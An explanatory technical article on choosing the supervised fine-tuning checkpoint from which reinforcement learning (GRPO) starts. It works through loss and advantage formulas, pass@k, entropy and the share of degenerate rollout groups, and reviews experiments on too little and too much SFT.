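# Choosing the checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: too little training, too much, and how the boundary is set

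## The two training stages and the checkpoint between them

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. To make it solve problems on request, they usually train it in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce, token by token, example solutions that people or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own attempts at a set of problems, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of both methods, describes SFT followed by RL as the common practice wherever a reliable reward is available.

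During SFT, the training software saves copies of the model's weights at intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint, and RL has to start from one of them. Developers label checkpoints by epoch. An epoch is one pass through all the example solutions. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter code-writing model on 5,000 programming problems in batches of 16, so an epoch took roughly 313 updates. They kept five checkpoints, from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. All five share an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe, and differ only in how long SFT had run.

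Running RL from every SFT checkpoint is rarely practical. The model has to generate each attempt in full, one token at a time, before RL can learn from it, and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that this generation takes up most of the time in each training step. Developers therefore choose a checkpoint using the evidence they have before RL begins, and their choices differ. For example, *SignalReasoner* (2026), a small model for wireless-signal mathematics, started RL from an intermediate SFT checkpoint rather than the final one.

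### What supervised fine-tuning optimises

It helps to treat the model as a policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a probability distribution over the answers it may give to a prompt, fixed by its weights $\theta$. SFT takes pairs of a problem $q$ and an example solution $\tau$ and adjusts the weights to lower a loss. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, write it as

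$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,\tau)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau|} \log \pi_\theta(\tau_t \mid q, \tau_{<t})\right]$$

Each position $t$ in the example adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token actually there. A token given probability 0.9 adds about 0.11, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. In one of Verma's runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps. If these losses are averages per token, the typical probability the model gave to the example's next token rose from about 0.28 to about 0.74.

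The formula has no term for whether an answer is right. If the example continues with "therefore" and the model would have written "so", the loss goes up, even though "so" is fine. The loss keeps falling until the example's tokens have probability 1, which leaves no probability for other wordings or methods. During this training, the model also predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, $\tau_{<t}$, and never from text it wrote itself.

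To see whether the learning carries over to new problems, developers compute the same loss on examples they kept out of training. This is the validation loss. Ding and colleagues, for instance, set aside 199 problems with their solutions. A training loss that falls while the validation loss rises is the usual sign of overfitting.

### What reinforcement learning optimises

A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. Much of the research on where SFT should stop uses an RL algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced the algorithm. One round of GRPO goes as follows.

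1. Take a problem and sample a group of $g$ rollouts from the policy.
2. Score each rollout. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with the known one; in programming it can run unit tests. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
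4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

Then the changed policy writes a new set of rollouts and the round repeats. In symbols, the advantage of rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_g)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_g)}$$

In Verma's example, four attempts at a question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so a rare success moves the policy much further than a common one. Some analyses don't divide by the standard deviation. Aphale and Liu use $A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$ in their derivations, which gives +0.875 and −0.125 in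 the same case. In both versions, if all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is called degenerate.

GRPO builds on an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward an attempt will get, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO compares the reward with the group mean instead, so it does not need the second model. Because all the rollouts in a group answer the same question, an average attempt scores near zero once the mean is subtracted, whether the problem is hard or easy.

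To keep updates small, the algorithm uses a clip that stops it from pushing a token's probability much beyond a narrow band around its value at the time of sampling. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. In *DeepSeekMath*, that reference is initially the model from which RL started, so the checkpoint is both the starting point and the model towards which the penalty pulls the policy back. Aphale and Liu switched the penalty off in their main runs, so their checkpoint served only as the starting point.

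### Text from outside and text from the model

The two stages look more alike in mathematics than they do in description. *DeepSeekMath* puts both into one template: take a problem $q$ and an answer $o$, and move the weights along

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} c_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where $c_t$ is a coefficient that sets the direction and the strength of the push. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO it is the advantage, plus a correction where the algorithm uses the drift penalty. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* goes a step further and treats SFT as a special case of RL, with a reward for reproducing the example solution.

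SFT takes $o$ from the dataset, while GRPO samples it from the policy. Almost all of the dispute over checkpoints stems from this difference.

Suppose the model would write a certain correct solution once in a million attempts. If the solution is in the SFT data, the model trains on it in every epoch, and its low probability gives it a high loss, about 13.8 for the whole text, so SFT pushes the model strongly toward it. Under GRPO with groups of eight, the same solution appears in about one group out of 125,000. Averaged over many samples, the RL update weights each possible answer by the probability the policy already gives it, so an answer with almost no probability has almost no influence, however high its reward. Verma concludes that RL can reshape the attempts a model already makes but cannot reinforce an attempt it never makes.

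RL's dependence on the model's own attempts also has an advantage. A model that learns only from examples is limited by whoever wrote them, while RL can reinforce a method that appears in no example, provided the model tries it and is rewarded for it. Whether the model finds a new method depends on how much its attempts vary when RL begins.

### Measuring success and spread

Two kinds of measurement describe a checkpoint before RL: how often its attempts succeed, and how much they differ.

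Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled attempt is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is. For a single problem with success probability $p$ it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which their model Codex succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. If those three made up the whole test, the scores would be:

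| Success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The third problem barely affects pass@1, but at $k=100$ it accounts for much of the remaining possible gain in pass@k. A high pass@k at large $k$ therefore means that the model can produce correct solutions, even if it rarely does.

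In practice nobody knows $p$, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct out of 20, the estimate of pass@10 is 0.76; the naive formula would give 0.65.

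Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the token probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most probable token. Aphale and Liu point out that a test at temperature zero reveals little about the attempts GRPO will train on, because their GRPO runs sample at temperature 1.

Entropy measures the spread. At a given point in an answer, with $p_v$ the probability of token $v$ coming next, it is

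$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

in nats, the unit that belongs to natural logarithms. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the entropy is 0.69 nats. At 0.9 against 0.1 it is 0.33, and at 0.99 against 0.01 it is 0.06. A model certain of its next token has entropy zero. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the entropy of a whole policy as the average of this quantity over the tokens of sampled answers and over prompts.

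Small differences in token probability compound over a long answer. If the most likely token has probability 0.99 at each of 400 positions, the model will write its most likely answer in about 2% of attempts. At 0.999, the figure is 67%, so most answers in a group of eight would be identical.

Papers measure entropy in different ways, so their figures are seldom directly comparable. Aphale and Liu, for example, measure it only at the point where the answer begins, which takes one pass through the model and no sampling. Entropy also doesn't show which tokens the probability is spread across, so it rises just as much when a model splits probability between nonsense tokens as when it splits it between two sound ways to start a proof.

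### Too little imitation, or too much

If SFT stops too soon, the model may not know the answer format, the tools or the kind of reasoning that the task requires. Its attempts then all fail, and RL has no success to reinforce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives an illustrative example in which RL might take a model from solving 10% of its problems to solving 80%, but cannot improve a model that solves none. If SFT goes on too long, the model may settle on one way of answering each problem. Its attempts at a problem then all succeed or all fail, and RL has no contrast to learn from. *POPE* (2026), a paper on RL for hard mathematics problems, describes how a model that starts with low entropy samples attempts with nearly the same opening, when the rare correct solution lies elsewhere. Together, these arguments suggest that the best checkpoint is somewhere in between.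 *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes its target as a checkpoint that has learned the substance of using tools but has not yet absorbed too much of the noise in the examples.

The arguments against too little and too much SFT don't establish where the optimum lies or how sharp it is. A base model already trained on a lot of mathematics may need very little SFT before some of its attempts succeed. Training on a large, varied set of examples may take many epochs to narrow a model's answers, if at all.

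Developers usually skip these questions, test each checkpoint after SFT, and hand the one with the highest score to RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit partly to the way companies divide the work. Separate teams often run SFT and RL, each with its own target, and the SFT team's target is the score after SFT. When the final model disappoints, it is then hard to tell whether the RL went wrong or the starting point was poor. There are still good reasons for the rule. The score is easy to measure, and a model that solves more problems at the start gives RL more successes to reinforce.

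But whoever follows it assumes that the best imitator is also the best learner. Ding and colleagues split the final performance into parts in a way that makes the assumption plain:

$$P_{\text{final}} = P_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta P_{\text{RL}}$$

The rule picks the checkpoint with the largest $P_{\text{SFT}}$, but another checkpoint can have a larger sum if its gain from RL, $\Delta P_{\text{RL}}$, is large enough to make up the difference. Suppose that, on a set of ten problems, checkpoint A solves each problem half the time, while checkpoint B always solves six and never solves the other four. The rule selects B because its pass@1 is 0.6, against 0.5 for A. But in every group of eight rollouts from B, all the rollouts get the same reward, so GRPO cannot improve B on these problems. More than 99% of the groups from A contain both successes and failures. Real checkpoints fall between these extremes,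 and experimental results differ on how far longer SFT moves a model from A towards B.

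## Why an under-trained model gives reinforcement learning no signal

Suppose developers end SFT early, with a checkpoint that solves a certain problem once in fifty attempts. Aphale and Liu work through the short calculation of how much GRPO can learn from that problem when rewards are right-or-wrong.

### The signal in one group

As before, $p$ is the chance that one rollout solves the problem, and $g$ is the number of rollouts in a group. Each reward $r_i$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The rollouts are independent because the model samples each one separately from the same policy. If $S$ of them succeed, the group's mean reward is $\bar r = S/g$.

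GRPO learns from the differences between rewards in a group, so their variance around the group mean is a natural measure of the signal. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, which makes the variance simple:

$$\sigma_G^2 = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}(r_i-\bar r)^2 = \bar r - \bar r^2$$

Now average over many groups. The mean of $\bar r$ is $p$. The mean of $\bar r^2$ is the variance of $\bar r$ plus the square of its mean, or $p(1-p)/g + p^2$. The difference is $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$, less a $g$-th part of the same amount:

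$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_G^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single attempt's outcome, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. The factor $1-1/g$ is already 7/8 at $g=8$, so a larger group increases it only slightly.

Aphale and Liu also use this variance to bound the size of the update. If the gradient of a rollout's log-probability has length at most $B$, the squared length of the update from the problem is on average at most $B^2$ times the expected variance. A tiny variance therefore guarantees a tiny update. Because this is only an upper bound, the update may not be useful even when the variance is large.

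A group is degenerate when every rollout fails, which has probability $(1-p)^g$, or when every rollout succeeds, which has probability $p^g$. The two cannot happen together, so the chance of a degenerate group is

$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

At $g=8$ the two formulas give:

| Success per attempt, $p$ | Expected variance | Degenerate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 99% |
| 0.02 | 0.017 | 85% |
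| 0.083 | 0.067 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.140 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| 0.98 | 0.017 | 85% |

When the model succeeds once in fifty attempts, 85% of the groups give it no learning signal, and nearly all the others contain exactly one success. Aphale and Liu work through this example for a checkpoint that had too much SFT and whose success rate then fell to 0.02 during RL, but the arithmetic is the same for a checkpoint that had too little. The table is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 98% of the time produces just as many degenerate groups. This matters little because the model has hardly anything left to learn from that problem.

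These variances apply to GRPO without division by the standard deviation. With the division, the squared advantages in any mixed group average exactly 1, whatever the split between successes and failures, so the average over all groups equals the share of groups that are mixed. Moving from $p=0.5$ to $p=0.02$ still cuts this average to about 15% of its value, compared with 8% without the division.

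In both formulas, $p$ is the success rate on a single problem, and using a benchmark average instead can mislead badly. The three programming problems of Chen and colleagues, for example, had success rates from 0.005 to 0.9, with an average of 0.36. Putting 0.36 into the formula predicts about 3% degenerate groups at $g=8$, but calculating the share for each problem and then averaging gives 54%. Any error from using the average is an underestimate, because the share of degenerate groups is a convex function of $p$. Aphale and Liu's 85% comes from a benchmark average of 0.02, so it is the lowest figure consistent with that average.

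### The success rate at which half the groups are wasted

Aphale and Liu define a threshold, $p^*(g)$, as the success rate at which half of all groups are degenerate:

$$(1-p^*)^g + (p^*)^g = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For groups of three or more, there is exactly one solution below 0.5, because the left side falls steadily from 1 at $p=0$ to $2^{1-g}$ at $p=0.5$. The solution is 0.159 for $g=4$, 0.083 for $g=8$, 0.042 for $g=16$ and 0.021 for $g=32$. From $g=8$ upwards the term $(p^*)^g$ is negligible, which leaves

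$$p^*(g) \approx 1 - 2^{-1/g} \approx \frac{0.69}{g}$$

When the success rate $p$ is small, the chance that all $g$ rollouts in a group fail is close to $e^{-pg}$, so it depends on $pg$, the expected number of successes. Half the groups contain a success when $pg$ is about 0.69, so doubling the group size only about halves the success rate needed to reach that point. The group must have 35 rollouts at $p=0.02$, 693 at $p=0.001$, and almost 700,000 at one in a million.

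Aphale and Liu conclude that a larger $g$ alone cannot make a model far below the threshold trainable again. This is right about the compute required, but a run below the threshold still receives some signal at every step. Suppose each training step has a budget of 512 rollouts, and the problems have $p=0.02$. Splitting the rollouts into groups of 8 gives 64 groups, of which about 9.5 are mixed. Groups of 16 give about 8.8 mixed groups, and groups of 32 about 7.6. The expected number of successful rollouts is about 10 in all three cases, because regrouping the same attempts creates no new successes.

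An experiment by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) is consistent with this. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, they applied RL to a small language model at various points of its pre-training, and a companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), describes how they varied the group size. They sampled 64 answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems, then put problems with at most 8 correct answers in a hard set and those with 16 or more in an easy set. From each set they drew 10,000 problems and ran GRPO with either 5 or 64 rollouts per problem. Both group sizes usually led to similar final scores. The model learned more from each problem with larger groups, but smaller groups needed less computation early in training.

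If $p$ is exactly zero, though, no group size helps. Filtering out the problems that every rollout fails saves computation but doesn't produce any successes, so something other than RL has to raise $p$ above zero first.

### What supervised fine-tuning has to supply

The simplest requirement is that the grader can find the answer. A program that checks mathematics looks for the final answer in a set place, such as inside a box, and gives zero to a correct answer written anywhere else. The success rate $p$ is therefore the chance that an attempt is gradable times the chance that a gradable attempt is correct. Suppose a model reasons correctly 60% of the time but puts the answer in the right place in only 2% of its attempts. Then $p$ is 0.012, and 91% of groups of eight are degenerate. If a little SFT raises the 2% to 95%, $p$ becomes 0.57 and only about 1% of groups are degenerate, even though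 the model's mathematics is no better.

RL can also teach a format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and rewarded it for following this layout, with the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. If every attempt in a group is wrong but only some follow the layout, their rewards still differ, and the model can learn the layout from that difference. This works only if some attempts follow the layout to begin with.

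A readable answer doesn't help if the model cannot solve the problem. Most tasks require combining several skills, and a model can have each skill without ever producing a complete solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. Each test problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both kinds. Qu gave three small models different amounts of SFT, then trained each with 150 GRPO updates, rewarding only fully correct sequences. The table gives pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after RL, averaged over three RL runs.

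| SFT examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |
| Both operations, never mixed | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, then 100 mixed sequences | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| Both operations, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |

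After SFT on each operation separately, all three models performed both almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at each. Two of the models gained nothing from RL until they were given a hundred examples of mixed sequences.

Gemma is only an apparent exception. It went from zero to 0.476 without any mixed examples on the test problems, but it did occasionally solve problems used for RL training. Qu checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 such problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Zero successes in a finite sample could mean that a solution is either impossible or just rare, and the success that matters is on the problems RL will use.

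The models trained only on rotation and 300 mixed sequences are harder to reconcile with the idea that skills come first. They still failed almost completely when Qu tested the addition on its own, but they sometimes used it correctly within a sequence, and RL built on those attempts. Qu concedes that measuring the separate skills has not yet been shown to predict anything beyond what complete solutions already predict. This is a toy task with small models, but it distinguishes separate skills from complete solutions, which ordinary benchmarks mix together, and the complete solutions mattered more.

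Long problems also require habits such as checking one's work. If a solution has 40 independent steps, each right with probability 0.9, and any uncorrected error makes the attempt fail, it succeeds 1.5% of the time. If the model catches and repairs half its errors, each step is right with probability 0.95 and the attempt succeeds 13% of the time. For groups of eight, this raises $p$ from well below $p^*$ to above it. The steps of a real solution are not independent, but a habit of checking can still matter most where $p$ is low.

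In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, whose evidence Qu summarises, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) identified four habits that go with successful improvement under RL: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits at the start gained less from the same RL, but further training on text rich in them before RL made the gains much larger. Two checkpoints with the same score can therefore respond differently to RL.

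### When a good average hides a missing case

A checkpoint can score well on average while almost never succeeding on the cases that matter most. Murphy and Saenz (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. In their simulation, patients arrive with chest or abdominal complaints and a hidden level of risk. A 4-billion-parameter medical language model asks about findings one at a time, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, and then commits to an action, which may be emergency treatment. The reward is the value of the action for that patient minus the question penalties. Because this reward is graded, the formulas for right-or-wrong rewards don't apply exactly, but GRPO still can't reinforce an action that no rollout takes.

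Murphy and Saenz know every probability in the simulator, so they could compute the best sequences of questions and actions and use them as SFT examples. For one checkpoint, they removed all the high-risk patients from the examples, and the model did not choose emergency treatment in any sampled attempt. For another, they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, and the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts.

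The second checkpoint does poorly on high-risk patients, although its overall results look fine. Its average reward was +0.337 over 200 test patients, and for 93% of them at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best achievable reward. On the 14 high-risk patients, however, the average was −0.285. These patients make up 7% of the test, so they lower the overall average by only about 0.05.

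Murphy and Saenz then tried to repair this second checkpoint with two variants of GRPO. One gave extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient, and the other trained the questioning and the final decision separately. The average reward on high-risk patients rose to +0.092 and +0.040, respectively. But before RL, at least one of twelve attempts had been close to the best possible for every high-risk patient, and afterwards this was true for only 14% and 36% of them. RL had moved the model towards strategies that avoid the worst outcomes and are easier to find than the right one. With one run per variant and 14 patients, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results show that sampling the right behaviour occasionally doesn't ensure that RL will strengthen it.

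Average reward can also rise while results on rare cases get worse. In a second task, reviewing requests for medication refills, RL after SFT raised the average reward from +0.318 to +0.431, mainly because the model asked fewer questions (1.3 per patient instead of 2.8). Its average reward on high-risk patients fell from +0.195 to +0.032. A developer who checks $p$ therefore has to check it separately for any rare group that matters, both before and after RL.

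### Models that skip supervised fine-tuning

Several successful models contradict the suggestion above that RL needs SFT first. The best known is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model of 671 billion parameters with no SFT, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition for American high-school students.

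Like DeepSeek, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports significant gains from RL without SFT across varied open base models. It adds that starting from conventional SFT may hold back advanced reasoning. Without SFT, however, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its developers put a small SFT stage back in for its successor, DeepSeek-R1.

Bansal and colleagues tested how early in pre-training RL can begin. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. From each of several checkpoints, they ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. After only 4 billion tokens, 8% of pre-training, RL alone raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, even though the model had never trained on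 the worked solutions.

The order of training also affected the range of problems the model could solve. RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from the base model, but when it followed SFT, it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues infer that SFT, rather than RL, restricts exploration in the usual sequence. SFT also lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, while RL left them almost unchanged.

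The results have limits, most of which fit the missing-signal explanation. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending only on the random seed. The team ran four seeds for these early checkpoints and, according to the companion post, reported the best one, so 18% is what RL can achieve from there, not what a developer should expect. The post also says that good and bad seeds had almost identical reward curves in training and diverged only on new problems. A lack of signal cannot explain that divergence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model was sometimes learning superficial patterns.

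The comparison above gave SFT one worked solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues used all the solutions in their dataset, about 23 per problem, SFT alone beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, RL alone improved the original model but did not catch up with SFT. A model four times as large started with a better score but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pre-training increased the gain from RL, and RL alone then matched SFT.

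A third case comes from outside mathematics. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a model that answers questions by searching an encyclopedia, recording facts and then replying. It has to write each step as a JSON object, a structured format that a program can execute. The developers compared RL from the start with RL after a short SFT stage, which used 600 examples for two epochs. They scored exact matches with the reference answers, averaged over seven test sets:

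| Training | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| No extra SFT | 34.9 | 51.2 |
| 600 SFT examples first | 32.3 | 49.5 |

SFT did not raise the final score, but it made training more stable. Without it, some runs collapsed partway through and the model began to write garbled JSON that no program could execute. The developers never saw this after SFT. The table is weak evidence that SFT did harm, because the gap of 1.7 points is small and the version with SFT scored higher on two of the seven test sets. The SFT examples help explain why the score did not rise. The developers had sampled them from the same model and kept only the correct, well-formed attempts, so they showed the model only what it could already do.

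### What these models have in common

In all three cases the model succeeded some of the time before RL began. The search agent started from an instruction-tuned model that answered about a third of the questions correctly. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. This is well above the 4.2% threshold for groups of 16, although a test average can only suggest the success rates on the training problems. Even on the hardest of MATH's five levels, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy was about 55% near the start of training.

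The base model also had some useful reasoning habits. DeepSeek reports that words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during RL, and describes one passage, in which the model stops to reconsider, as an "aha moment". In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the base model already produced such moments before RL. They also found that the Qwen2.5 base models, which many experiments of this kind use, reason well even without a prompt template, and suggest that this may come from their pre-training data. A model that skips SFT may therefore have already learned from similar examples during pre-training.

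The half-trained model of Bansal and colleagues is the most demanding test because it began RL with a success rate of about 2%. RL still improved it, even though 85% of groups of eight would be degenerate if every problem had that success rate. This may be partly because the 2% is an average, so some problems were easier. The reward for correct formatting also made scores differ within groups in which every answer was wrong. Across their checkpoints, a higher pass@k before RL generally went with a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. Bansal and colleagues propose pass@k before RL as a test of whether RL will work that takes little compute.

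The idea predates reasoning models. Choshen and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that RL was likely to improve translations mainly where the pre-trained model was already close to producing the correct one.

An algorithm that learns from its own successes needs some to start with, but the experiments show that it can need very few. In Qu's task, a handful of solved problems in 128,000 attempts was enough for Gemma, while two similar models with no recorded successes stayed at zero. So the useful comparison is between $p$ and the number of attempts the developers can run. A company that samples millions of rollouts can start from a weaker checkpoint than a laboratory that samples thousands.

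The minimum amount of SFT therefore depends on the base model and the task, and can be small or even zero. In Qu's experiment, 100 mixed examples were enough for models that knew both operations, and 300 for models that knew only one. But $p$ kept rising beyond that minimum. For Qwen3-1.7B with both operations, going from 100 to 300 examples raised pass@1 before RL from 0.064 to 0.751, and the score after RL from 0.452 to 0.988. If too few successes were the only risk, developers would have no reason to stop SFT early.

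## How longer supervised training narrows a model's outputs

The reason to stop SFT is that its loss keeps falling until the model assigns all the probability to the example's tokens and none to other tokens that would also have led to a correct answer.

### From the loss to a single continuation

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out what one SFT update does to the logits. If $i$ is the example's token, $p_j$ the current probability of token $j$, and $\eta$ the size of the step, the changes are

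$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(1-p_i), \qquad \Delta z_j = -\eta\,p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq i$$

The example's token gains exactly what the others lose, and the most likely alternatives lose the most. Li and colleagues illustrate this with four tokens that have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the example's. Repeating the update with $\eta = 1$ gives:

| Updates | Example's token | All other tokens | Entropy (nats) |
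|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The first update already makes the example's token the most probable, with almost no loss of entropy. The other nine updates keep the same top choice but remove most of the spread. Li and colleagues point out that the loss has no natural stopping point, so training keeps moving probability to the example's token until the alternatives have none left. If the example reads "I like coffee", training also lowers the probability of "tea", which would have been fine. In a real model, all contexts share the same weights, so the logits can't move this freely, but training pushes them in the same direction.

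Variety would survive if the data contained it. If "I like" occurred many times, followed by "coffee" in 60% of cases and "tea" in 40%, the loss would be lowest when the model assigned those probabilities. Pre-training comes closer to this because it covers so much text. In an SFT dataset, the first hundred tokens of a worked solution usually occur only once, so each later position has a single recorded continuation. During the first epoch the model sees each solution once and learns mainly what the solutions have in common. In later epochs it can also lower the loss by memorising individual solutions.

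RL normally uses different problems from SFT, so the narrowing matters only if it carries over to them. It did in the experiment by Aphale and Liu, who measured entropy at the start of the answer on 40 test problems. The average fell from 0.227 nats after 1.0 epoch of SFT to 0.120 after 5.8, though it rose from 0.156 to 0.171 between 2.9 and 3.8 epochs.

SFT does not always leave a model narrower than the base model, though. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a math-focused language model for three epochs on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They report that entropy collapsed rapidly during SFT, yet the fine-tuned model's final entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.15 for the base model. This could have happened if the first updates, on long solutions in an unfamiliar style, raised the entropy and later updates lowered it. The claim that longer SFT narrows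 a model's outputs therefore applies to later checkpoints compared with earlier ones in the same run.

### Why accuracy can rise while validation loss rises

A rising validation loss doesn't reliably show that training has gone too far, because it often begins while the model is still getting better at solving problems. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 51,200 updates per run, either as one pass over 51,200 solutions or as more passes over fewer. Average accuracy on three hard benchmarks rose from 17% with one pass to 39% with 32 passes. Over the same range, the training loss approached zero, the validation loss rose substantially, and the entropy on the validation examples fell.

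These results are compatible because accuracy depends on which token comes out on top, while the loss also depends on how much probability the right token gets when it does not. Consider an early and a late checkpoint, tested on a set of next-token predictions:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice is right | 60% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Probability of the right token in those cases | 0.6 | 0.99 |
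| Probability of the right token in the other cases | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Average loss | 0.95 | 1.39 |

The late checkpoint makes half as many mistakes, but each has a loss of 6.9 instead of 1.6, which more than cancels the improvement. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) gives a similar explanation for pre-training. It reports that models with a rising validation loss kept improving on multiple-choice tests because the gap in loss between the right option and the wrong ones kept growing. With worked solutions, validation loss can also rise because each validation example shows only one way of writing the answer, and a model that has settled on another sound way gives that example a low probability.

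However, a rising validation loss doesn't guarantee improvement. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that after about two epochs, validation loss rose and general instruction-following got worse, while scores on the trained task stayed level. The instruction-following score of one 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on a support task, fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that a large share of answers became more probable from one epoch to the next, and that the quality of these answers often fell.

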